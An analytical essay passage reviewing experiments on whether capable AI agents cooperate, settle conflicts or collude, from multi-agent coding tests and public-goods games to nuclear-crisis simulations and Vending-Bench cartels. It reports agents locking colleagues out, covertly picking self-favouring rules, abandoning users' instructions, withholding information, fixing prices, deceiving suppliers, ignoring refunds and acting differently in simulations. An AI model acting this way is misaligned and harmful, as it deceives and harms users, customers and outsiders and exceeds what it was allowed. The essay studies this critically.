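The 98 per cent figure covers only how the episodes ended, so it is weaker evidence that capable models make peace than it seems. In some runs with Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, one agent won by locking the others out, and only later reversed the lockout and agreed to a truce. One Mythos Preview agent described cutting off the others as aggressive and possibly harmful to real colleagues, but weighed this against an endless conflict that would make the program unusable. An agent that has already won can offer a truce at little risk, and the agents it defeated can do little if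 it chooses not to.

In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a tournament to compare how well the program ran in each language, and the best version would win. The agent working in Rust saw that it would probably win, and called its own proposal self-serving but principled. It looked for criteria that would favour Rust but seem neutral enough for the others to accept, and reminded itself not to be seen choosing them for that reason. The losers accepted the result and abandoned their own users' instructions.

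The tournament served the same purpose as Powell's lottery for an indivisible prize, except that nobody had to force the losers to comply. The losers may have been right to accept biased criteria if the alternative was a conflict that nobody could win. But the agent that proposed the rules got most of the benefit of peace.

Because the Mythos models often used force successfully before they made peace, Anthropic concludes that prosocial behaviour and other capabilities are "orthogonal", meaning that one can vary without the other. That conclusion seems too strong, since Mythos 5 was among the most capable models in the test and made peace in nearly every episode. The evidence better supports the narrower point that a capable model can also use force more quickly. The experiment cannot show why Mythos 5 made peace so often, because Anthropic's training methods may have changed between models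 along with their capability.

A second Anthropic experiment shows that agents can also avoid conflict by working on separate files. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had twelve hours to build a fantasy game together. Agents on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed hundreds of changes to the shared code, many of which clashed, and their groups accepted few of them. Groups on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview accepted most proposals, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high acceptance rate with much work on shared files. Working separately makes sense when the work can be divided, but it would not have helped three agents competing over the same program.

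### Help that costs nothing

In most of the conflicts described so far, an agent could gain something by refusing to cooperate. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) removed that motive in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*. Ten copies of one model worked for 20 rounds in a simulated company. Each agent always had two tasks, and each task required four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. A public directory showed which agents had each piece. Asking and sending were free, and an agent that sent information kept its own copy. An agent earned $10,000 for each task it completed and nothing for helping others, but all the agents had instructions to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue.

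A selfish agent in this company has no reason either to help or to refuse, so an agent that follows its instructions should always help. A simple program that asked for everything it needed, answered every request and submitted every finished task completed 204 tasks on average, which Yadav and colleagues used as the optimum. They then automated one half of the exchange at a time. In one version, the system made all the requests, and the agents only had to answer them and submit their work. In another, the system answered every request, and the agents only had to ask and submit.

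| Model | Tasks completed, as % of the optimum | With requests automated | With answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 71 | 76 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 31 | 86 | 26 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |

The number of tasks completed, in the first column, shows almost no relation to capability. Yadav and colleagues measured capability by each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers, and found a correlation of 0.16. A correlation of 1 would mean that tasks completed rose in a straight line with the rating, and 0 would mean there was no such trend. But with only eight models, the usual 95 per cent range for the true correlation runs from about −0.61 to 0.78, so the result is compatible with more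 capable models being much better or much worse at this kind of cooperation. The rating is also a rough measure of capability, since people may prefer an answer for its style.

In the table's most striking contrast, OpenAI's o3 reached 17 per cent of the optimum, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50 per cent. That advantage almost disappeared when the system made the requests, with o3 scoring 15 per cent and o3-mini 17 per cent. When the system supplied the answers, both models scored above 90 per cent, which shows that they could do the rest of the job.

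Yadav and colleagues say scores were low with automated requests because agents withheld or delayed information. For o3, the agents' private notes support this. About 39 per cent of them mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage, compared with 0.1 per cent of o3-mini's notes. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". When requests were automated, o3-mini exchanged about 23 messages for each completed task, compared with about 4 otherwise, so it may have struggled with the volume.

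Besides withholding information, o3 failed to submit many tasks it could have completed. With requests automated, it submitted only 43 per cent of the tasks for which it had everything it needed, and o3-mini submitted 61 per cent. Some of the shortfall that looks like unwillingness to help therefore came from agents not handing in finished work. The two models' nearly identical scores may have different causes, and neither score measures only willingness to cooperate.

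Anthropic found a large difference between models in another task that required agents to share information. Groups of four had to choose between two options, such as candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, and the facts that favoured the right one were divided among them. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 per cent for groups on other models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right, so the weaker groups failed to share what they knew or to listen to each other. These agents had to recognise which of their facts mattered, whereas those in Yadav and colleagues' company only had to answer requests. Capability may therefore help more when agents have to work out what cooperation requires.

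### Models that reason before they choose

A reasoning model works through intermediate steps before it answers, which makes it better at problems such as mathematics. Several studies in 2025 tested whether this also makes a model more cooperative. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) uses a game in which each member of a group of four has 100 points and can keep them or contribute them to a common project. The project doubles all contributions and divides them equally among the four. Each member who contributes gets back only 50 points from that contribution, a loss of 50, while each of the other three gains 50. If everyone contributes, each ends with 200 points.

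The researchers tested a reasoning and a non-reasoning version from four companies, 100 times each.

| Company | Contributed without reasoning | Contributed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o and o1) | 96% | 20% |
| Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash, without and with "Thinking") | 100% | 2% |
| DeepSeek (V3 and R1) | 23% | 0% |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking) | 99% | 93% |

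Reasoning was associated with less cooperation in every pair, but the size of the drop varied enormously. GPT-4o and o1 differ in training as well as reasoning, so comparing them can't show which difference caused the drop. The two Claude conditions differed only in whether reasoning was switched on, and contributions were almost the same in both.

Reasoning can make a model less cooperative even without new training, although Claude's results show that it doesn't have to. When asked to write out its reasoning in 15 steps, GPT-4o contributed only 33 per cent of the time, down from 96 per cent. Asking it to reconsider its first answer cut contributions by about 58 per cent.

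In a single round, an agent that wants as many points as possible for itself should keep its points whatever the others do, and a model that works this out has understood the game. The instructions did not specify whether the model should maximise its own score or the group's, yet one of GPT-4o's chains of reasoning included a step about ensuring self-interest. Reasoning may have helped the model pursue a goal it had assumed, without giving it a reason to prefer that goal.

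If the game repeats, contributing can be an equilibrium under grim trigger when the discount factor is at least one third (T is 250, R is 200 and P is 100). In a ten-round version, all-GPT-4o groups contributed at a very high rate, while all-o1 groups contributed only about 20 per cent of the time. In groups with two of each, o1 became somewhat more cooperative and GPT-4o much less cooperative, and the overall rate fell from 57.5 per cent to below 50. Li and Shirado told the models that future interactions were uncertain, but not that the game would repeat, so a model that treated each round as possibly the last had a selfish reason to keep its points.

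In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), agents could pay to enforce cooperation. Seven agents played 15 rounds and could contribute up to 20 tokens in each. They could also choose between a group whose members could reward and punish each other and one whose members could not. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took three from its target. Without rewards or punishments, each agent would end a round with 52 tokens if everyone contributed fully and 40 if nobody contributed.

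The reasoning models contributed less on average than the others. o1-mini gave 5.4 tokens a round, GPT-4o gave 13.7 and Llama-3.3-70B gave 18.7. Human volunteers in the experiment that inspired the game gave 18.3. But when the researchers ran o3-mini at three levels of reasoning, more reasoning led to larger contributions.

| o3-mini's reasoning setting | Average contribution | Average payoff per round | Punishments per reward |
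|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9.3 | 43.7 | 0.22 |
| Medium | 11.1 | 41.5 | 0.71 |
| High | 12.6 | 37.0 | 0.88 |

At the high setting, the agents contributed more than at the other settings but ended up with less than the 40 tokens they would have had if nobody had contributed. Punishment probably explains the loss, since each token spent on it destroys four in total. Contributions were also split, with about two thirds at 15 tokens or more and nearly a third at 5 or less. These agents would count as more cooperative if cooperation were measured by contributions alone, but less cooperative if it were measured by what they gained from it.

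### Intelligence and cooperation in people

Research on people gives some reason to expect that intelligence helps cooperation most when a game repeats. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, formed groups that differed in intelligence but were otherwise very similar. Over time, the more intelligent groups cooperated much more. The effect was strong in games where a player had to weigh an immediate gain against later losses, as in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and largely disappeared in games without this trade-off.

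This fits the theory of repeated games. It also suggests that a single-round public-goods game is a poor test of the benefits of intelligence, because players have no later loss to foresee.

Li and Shirado compare their models with a 2012 finding by Rand and colleagues that people who decided quickly in a public-goods game contributed more. Rand and colleagues concluded that people may cooperate by intuition and become selfish when they reflect, an interpretation researchers still dispute. It also concerns how long people think, which is different from how well they reason. Someone may decide slowly because the game confuses them.

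Intelligent people in laboratory experiments are only loosely comparable to capable models. The people bring their own motives and have often learned from experience how others treat cheats. Developers give a language model many of its motives and can change them between versions.

### Instructions that change the result

Small changes to the instructions or rewards can matter as much as the choice of model. When Yadav and colleagues paid agents $1,000 for each piece of information they sent, o3's output rose from 34 tasks to 100. Telling agents to ask for what they needed, answer requests and submit immediately raised GPT-5-mini's output from 79 to 157. Hiding the other agents' earnings raised o3-mini's output by 29 per cent but reduced Claude Sonnet 4's by 15 per cent.

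*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports that models tend to cooperate when they expect several rounds and know that the game is not zero-sum. In one game, two agents bid for shares of a network's capacity. Each pays its bid and receives a share in proportion to it, and the whole capacity is worth 2 to either agent.

If both agents bid 0.5, which is a Nash equilibrium, each gets half the capacity and a payoff of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half but its payoff rises to 0.9, at the expense of whoever receives the bids. Each agent then has an incentive to cheat, because raising its own bid to about 0.35 would give it a payoff of about 1.2 for that round.

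Agents told to maximise their payoff in the current round settled on the Nash equilibrium. Agents told to maximise their total over many rounds changed their choices slowly and cautiously. Agents cooperated most clearly when the prompt explained why lower bids would help both sides, recommended a low bid as a signal, and told them to match low bids and punish high ones. This shows that the model, Google's Gemini Pro, can carry out a cooperative strategy, but it is much weaker evidence that the model would choose one without being told to.

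The cooperation also had limits. In a related game about how much to produce, agents became more selfish near the end and stopped cooperating in the last round, as theory predicts for players who know when the game will end. In larger groups, cooperation failed if agents saw only the total of everyone's choices, although they needed only the total to calculate their own payoffs. Yao and colleagues suggest that the models were reasoning about fairness, which requires knowing what each other agent did.

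Deadlines had an even larger effect in a military setting. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Their options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The most conciliatory action any model took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9 per cent of actions.

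Against the other two models, GPT-5.2 lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. Without a deadline it usually held back, and its rivals learned that they could press it safely. Under a deadline it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game. Twice it chose a less extreme action that the simulation's random accidents escalated to all-out nuclear war. A test that used only games without a deadline would have made the model look reliably cautious.

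The crises are weaker evidence about whether models can settle. The models may have refused to concede because the game gave them little reason to do so. Every game ended with a winner, either by knockout or on the final balance between the two sides, so the scoring left little room for a compromise that suited both. Some scenarios included a warning that a player's opportunity might not come again, which amounts to the shift in power that Fearon considers a cause of war. The deadlines also came with different stories, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the stakes.

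### Copies, strangers and tests

Most of these experiments put copies of one model together, which may make a truce easier to reach. Anthropic's agents apologised to rivals that were disposed to apologise back. A Mythos 5 agent facing two Opus 4.6 agents might have had no truce to join, and the results don't show whether it would then have held out, given in or locked them out permanently.

But similar models can still escalate against each other. In Payne's simulation, two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 reached nuclear use by the fourth turn, and their game ended by the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear warnings. These games used different scenarios, so the difference may not come entirely from the models. However, in the same scenario that GPT-5.2 played against itself, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats of strategic nuclear attack. The models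 therefore behaved very differently even when the scenario was the same, though this comparison rests on single games.

The Concordia contest at NeurIPS 2024, a machine-learning conference, tested how well agents cooperate with strangers. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports that 25 teams submitted agents to play in five kinds of story. Merchants haggled over prices, workers decided whether to strike, friends chose a pub, two villages negotiated an alliance against raiders, and contestants on a reality show played games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. The teams did not know which version of a story their agents would face or who the other players would be. An agent either joined a group of strangers or played in a group made up mostly of its own copies, with a few strangers added.

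The average score was 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only five agents clearly beat a simple "rational" agent that the organisers used as a baseline. Agents did worse when a story required them to persuade others, negotiate, follow conventions or discourage antisocial behaviour. Several teams said their agents had scored much higher in the practice scenarios, so the teams may have tuned their agents too closely to those scenarios.

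Every agent in the contest ran on the same small model, Gemma 2, and the teams could change only the code around it, so the contest doesn't test whether a more capable model would cooperate better. It does show that the code matters, because agents with the same model scored differently. Smith and colleagues found that the best agents stood out mainly for their ability to persuade, which could also help an agent talk others into a bad deal.

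Models may also behave differently if they recognise a test. Li and Shirado told their models at the start that they were in a study, and the games they used are so famous that they probably appear in the models' training data. Anthropic's programming task looked much more like ordinary work. If capable models are better at recognising a test, and act more cooperatively when they do, experiments will overstate the benefits of capability. Experiments could also understate those benefits, because a model that recognises a textbook game may give the textbook answer, which is to defect.

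### Separating capability from disposition

None of these experiments changes how capable a model is while holding constant how it is disposed to treat others. Researchers could try to do this by starting from one model and preparing a weaker and a stronger version of it, perhaps by stopping the training of one early. They would then train a copy of each to give weight to the other side's payoff, and another copy of each to care only about winning. That makes four agents. Suppose that, in contests where a settlement is available, they settle this often:

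| Disposition | Weaker version | Stronger version |
|---|---|---|
| Gives weight to the other side's payoff | 60% | 90% |
| Cares only about winning | 40% | 10% |
| Average | 50% | 50% |

In this invented example, capability has a large effect on both kinds of agent, but the effects cancel out on average. An experimenter who mixed the two kinds would find no correlation and might conclude that capability made no difference. Something similar could explain Yadav and colleagues' result, in which Gemini-2.5-Pro used its abilities to help and o3 tried to bargain. Larger networks also had opposite effects in Gathering and Wolfpack.

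The researchers would have to check that their training had changed capability but not disposition. They could measure capability on tasks that involve no other agents, and disposition by giving each version points to divide with a stranger who cannot respond. If the stronger version shared more, the two versions would also differ in disposition, and the comparison could not isolate the effect of capability.

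Some of the contests should be zero-sum, so that a concession only benefits the other side. In the rest, the researchers would know the bargaining range and could ask each agent, before it played, to name a division that both sides would prefer to fighting. This would separate agents that cannot find a settlement from agents that find one and reject it. The researchers would also record how the agents divided the gains, what they destroyed, and whether anyone outside the agreement lost by it. A truce reached after a lockout would then count differently from a truce kept from the start.

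Each agent should face copies of itself, the other three agents and simple programs that always cooperate, always fight or respond in kind. The same contest should appear in several forms, such as a dispute over water, a shared budget or a piece of software, with and without a deadline. Some versions should look like routine work, to show whether the agents behave differently when a contest looks like a test.

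Repeating the contest many times gives a precise result for these four agents but says little about other models. To detect a correlation of size r between capability and cooperation, with an 80 per cent chance of success and the usual 5 per cent standard of significance, a study needs roughly

n = 3 + (2.8 / artanh r)²

independent models, where artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent. For a correlation of 0.5 this comes to about 29 models, and for 0.3 about 85. Eight models are enough only if the correlation is about 0.85 or higher. Since several models often come from the same company and share much of their training, the real requirement is probably larger.

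Outside researchers can't retrain the models that companies keep private, so they would have to use models whose developers publish the internal settings, or weights. These models are usually less capable than the best private ones. The companies could run the experiment on their strongest models, but they would be testing their own products. They could make the results easier to trust by letting outsiders choose the contests and by publishing every run.

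## Who pays when artificial agents cooperate

Agents that avoid a fight may harm others by doing so. If two sellers stop undercutting each other and agree on a higher price, both earn more because their customers pay more. This is collusion, meaning cooperation that harms people outside the agreement. It takes much the same skills as making peace, because the sellers have to find terms that suit them both and trust each other to keep them. AI systems that get better at settling disputes may therefore get better at collusion too.

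The agents' own users can also lose. An AI agent usually acts for someone, and it can end a conflict with another agent by giving up what its user wanted.

### A price agreement between two sellers

Suppose two sellers run drinks machines side by side and buy each bottle for $1.50. Every day, 100 people consider buying one bottle each. Sixty would pay up to $3.00, and the other 40 up to $2.00. Competition keeps the price at $1.60 until the sellers agree to raise it. A buyer's gain is the most they would have paid minus the price.

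| Price | Bottles sold | Sellers' profit | Buyers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.60 (competition) | 100 | $10 | $100 | $110 |
| $1.90 (agreement) | 100 | $40 | $70 | $110 |
| $2.50 (agreement) | 60 | $60 | $30 | $90 |

At $1.90, everyone still buys. The sellers gain $30 and the buyers lose $30, so the agreement only moves money from one group to the other. At $2.50, 40 people go without a drink. Compared with competition, the sellers gain $50 and the buyers lose $70. The total falls by $20 because each of those 40 people valued a bottle at 50 cents more than it cost to supply. Total welfare, measured this way, falls when an agreement prevents trades that are worth more than they cost.

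An agreement can do harm even if it leaves the total amount of money unchanged, because the total doesn't reflect who has the money. If the customers are poorer than the sellers, each dollar they lose probably matters more to them than to the sellers who gain it.

Agreeing to sell less can also help outsiders. If four fishing boats agree to limit their catch, fish will cost more this year, but without a limit there may be none to buy in ten years. The households that drained the shared energy reserve needed an agreement like this. Whether outsiders gain depends largely on whether the agreement preserves something they will use later, as a catch limit does and a drinks cartel does not.

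The two sellers face a Prisoner's Dilemma. At $2.50, each earns $30 a day. If one secretly charges $2.49, it attracts all 60 customers and earns $59.40. If they compete, each earns $5. When they deal with each other every day, the threat of a permanent price war can sustain the agreement if the discount factor is at least 54 per cent. With eight sellers sharing the same customers, the threshold rises to about 89 per cent, because each has a smaller profit to protect. A cartel should therefore be harder to sustain with many sellers, provided that each makes its own decisions.

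### Agents that set prices

Simple software can learn to collude without being instructed to. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), the economists Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello had learning algorithms repeatedly set prices against each other. The algorithms learned by trial and error to charge more than the competitive price, without communicating. If one cut its price, a temporary price war followed, and prices then gradually rose again. In the theory of repeated games, this kind of punishment sustains cooperation.

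Language models can collude without this long period of trial and error. Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a Bertrand game, in which sellers of the same product compete on price. Each agent paid a wholesale price of 10 and tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately, and by round 3 they had explicitly agreed on price floors. In round 1, one agent wrote to the others that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate which part of the market each would serve.

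When Anthropic removed all direct communication between the agents, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public listings board. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but matching prices are weaker evidence, because identical sellers in fierce competition also end up charging the same price, close to what they paid. Anthropic does not report how far the matched prices were above the 10 the sellers paid, so we can't tell collusion from competition here. If the prices were well above 10, the result is worrying, because a ban on price-fixing agreements is hard to enforce against sellers that never exchange a message.

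### Cartels in a simulated vending business

The company Andon Labs tests AI agents by having them run simulated vending machines. Its Vending-Bench 2 gives a single model a year to make as much money as it can. In a second test, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay each other.

In an Arena game early in 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel with its three rivals. Tangermann reports in *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* that the price of bottled water rose to $3 and that the model congratulated itself on its "pricing coordination". The cartel harmed customers, but Claude also harmed its partners. It steered them to expensive suppliers, which it denied months later, and sold chocolate bars at a large markup to those that were badly short of stock.

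Later models did not follow a steady trend. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, but less than its predecessors did. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five Arena games between Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a newer Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5. Only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices, and Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals while GPT-5.5 never did. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in ten.

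Fable 5 colluded knowingly. In one game it called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered proposing it under the name "market stabilization".

In the July 2026 Arena round, Claude Opus 5 competed against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that none of them sell for less than $2.15. According to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026), Sol cut its own price to $2.14 as soon as the others agreed. Inc. Russia adds that Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus 5 then matched Sol's price, and Sol asked the simulation's management to fine or disqualify Opus 5 for matching it.

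TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements across all runs, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi K3. These numbers show how far the models could trust each other but are a poor measure of harm to the public. A seller usually breaks a price agreement by charging less, which is good for customers. In Sol's case, customers saved only a cent a bottle and still paid 64 cents more than the wholesale price.

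Other conduct hurt customers more clearly. Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six Arena runs. It also set up as a wholesaler, offered rivals discounts only if they charged the retail prices it wanted, and threatened a price war if they refused. It paid $8.54 in refunds over the six runs, while Sol paid $655.

Several press reports misstate how much Opus 5 earned while competing with other models. TechRepublic and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) both give the figure as $11,182, which Andon Labs' own leaderboard lists as Opus 5's average over five runs by itself. For the July Arena round, TechFeed reports about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3. The mix-up makes it look as though Opus 5 set a record by breaking agreements, but it had no rivals to make agreements with in the record runs.

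By September, the harm had shifted to suppliers. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that these three newer models did not collude, but all deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and xAI's Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments. The models averaged between about $7,900 and $10,500 each in four Arena games, so they made money without a cartel.

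All these results come from a small number of simulated games. The researchers say that the models knew they were in a simulation and that the test can't reliably rank models by trustworthiness. Fable 5, for example, reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation. A model that behaves badly only when it thinks nobody real can be hurt is less dangerous than these games suggest, but it could still hurt people if it ever mistook a real situation for a simulation.

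### When an agent gives up what its user wanted

Anthropic's Mythos 5 agents held a tournament to decide which language a shared program would use. The losing agents abandoned their users' instructions, although no user had agreed to a tournament.

Yielding was not necessarily wrong, since at least two of the three users were bound to be disappointed. An instruction to rewrite a program also does not plausibly include permission to lock colleagues out of their accounts, so an agent that is doing this should stop, whatever its rivals do.

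But an agent can stop the sabotage without conceding the program. It can leave everything as it is and ask its user what to do, which takes some time but keeps the options open. If it concedes, it settles a question the user might have wanted to contest.

Suppose three teams each want the program in a different language and have no use for it in the other two. Getting its choice is worth 30 to the Rust team, 100 to the Go team and 40 to the TypeScript team. If the agents hold a speed test and Rust wins, the total benefit is 30. A manager who asked all three teams would choose Go, for a benefit of 100. The agents can run the test themselves and may all prefer it to an endless conflict, but only the teams know how much each language matters to them.

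Each user speaks for only one team, so the decision should go to someone with authority over the whole program. If two companies in a dispute have no common superior, each agent could take the proposed terms back to its own user.

An agent that asked its user about everything would be much less useful. Anthropic describes this as a trade-off between autonomy and oversight. A user could reduce the problem by setting limits in advance, such as letting the agent concede anything worth less than $100 and requiring it to ask about the rest. TechRepublic recommends a similar threshold for decisions that affect outsiders, such as price changes and refund denials.

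A user's approval cannot justify a price cartel, though, because the user benefits while the customers pay. Users have no right to give up the interests of anyone but themselves, and that includes the interests of outsiders who have no dealings with the agents. In July 2026, for example, AI agents in an OpenAI test worked together to break into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

### Whether competition between AI systems protects people

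Competition between AI systems might protect outsiders when the systems' users won't. Members of any cartel have a reason to undercut it, and a seller that stays out can take its customers. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* reports that GPT-5.5 won its Arena round simply by offering lower prices. Customers gain from a rival like that even if they never learn that the others tried to fix prices.

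Having many sellers protects customers less if the sellers are alike. The calculation in which eight sellers find it harder to collude than two assumes that each decides independently. If all eight leave their pricing to copies of one model, they may behave more like a single seller, because copies tend to act alike. Customers might be safer with three sellers that use different models, as long as at least one of those models refuses to collude.

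Competition also does little to prevent harm that customers discover only after paying. They can compare prices before they buy, but not how sellers handle refund requests. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money because there was no clear penalty. On average, it paid about $108 less in refunds per run than Sol did. If a seller earns 64 cents a bottle, ignoring refunds loses money only if it drives away more than about 170 sales a year, or one every two days. A shop with regular customers might lose that many, but the Arena machines stood on a busy tourist street, where many customers probably wouldn't have returned anyway.

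Customers may benefit when a seller cheats someone else. Claude World, an unofficial summary of Andon Labs' work, reports that Opus 4.6 got a 40 per cent discount by falsely telling a supplier that it bought from nobody else. A seller with that discount would pay 90 cents for a $1.50 bottle. It could charge $1.40, less than an honest rival pays for the bottle, and still earn 50 cents. Competition would then drive the honest seller out of business, while customers got cheaper drinks at the supplier's expense.

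The pressure to cheat grows with the penalty for losing. According to *Andon Labs*, a page of notes on Anthropic's safety testing, the instructions in one version of the Arena included a threat to shut down all but the most profitable agents. Companies are unlikely to make this threat explicitly, but they will presumably replace agents that earn too little.

Harmful conduct did not always lead to a win, however. Sol paid about $109 a run in refunds, less than 2 per cent of its reported balance. That was far more than Opus 5 paid, and Sol still finished ahead of it. Fable 5 started every cartel in its five Arena games and finished last. These results show that an agent can win without the worst of this behaviour, but not that honesty is profitable, since the models differed in many other ways.

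In the Arena, agents could report each other to management, but every report received the same automatic reply and no action followed. Authorities in a real market can penalize collusion. In the example of the two sellers, fixing the price at $2.50 raises each seller's profit by $25 a day. If the authorities detect one day of collusion in ten, the fine for each detected day has to exceed $250 per seller to make collusion unprofitable.

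Clear instructions may also help. TechRepublic cites research in which telling models not to use coercion reduced the worst escalation in every model tested, and recommends that companies explicitly forbid price coordination, false claims to suppliers and refusals of valid refunds. Fable 5 could already identify price-fixing as illegal, so an agent may need a rule in its instructions and someone to check that it complies.

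Whoever does the checking will need to consider more than the agents' complaints about each other. If the Arena's management had done what Sol asked, it would have punished Opus 5 for cutting the price of water.
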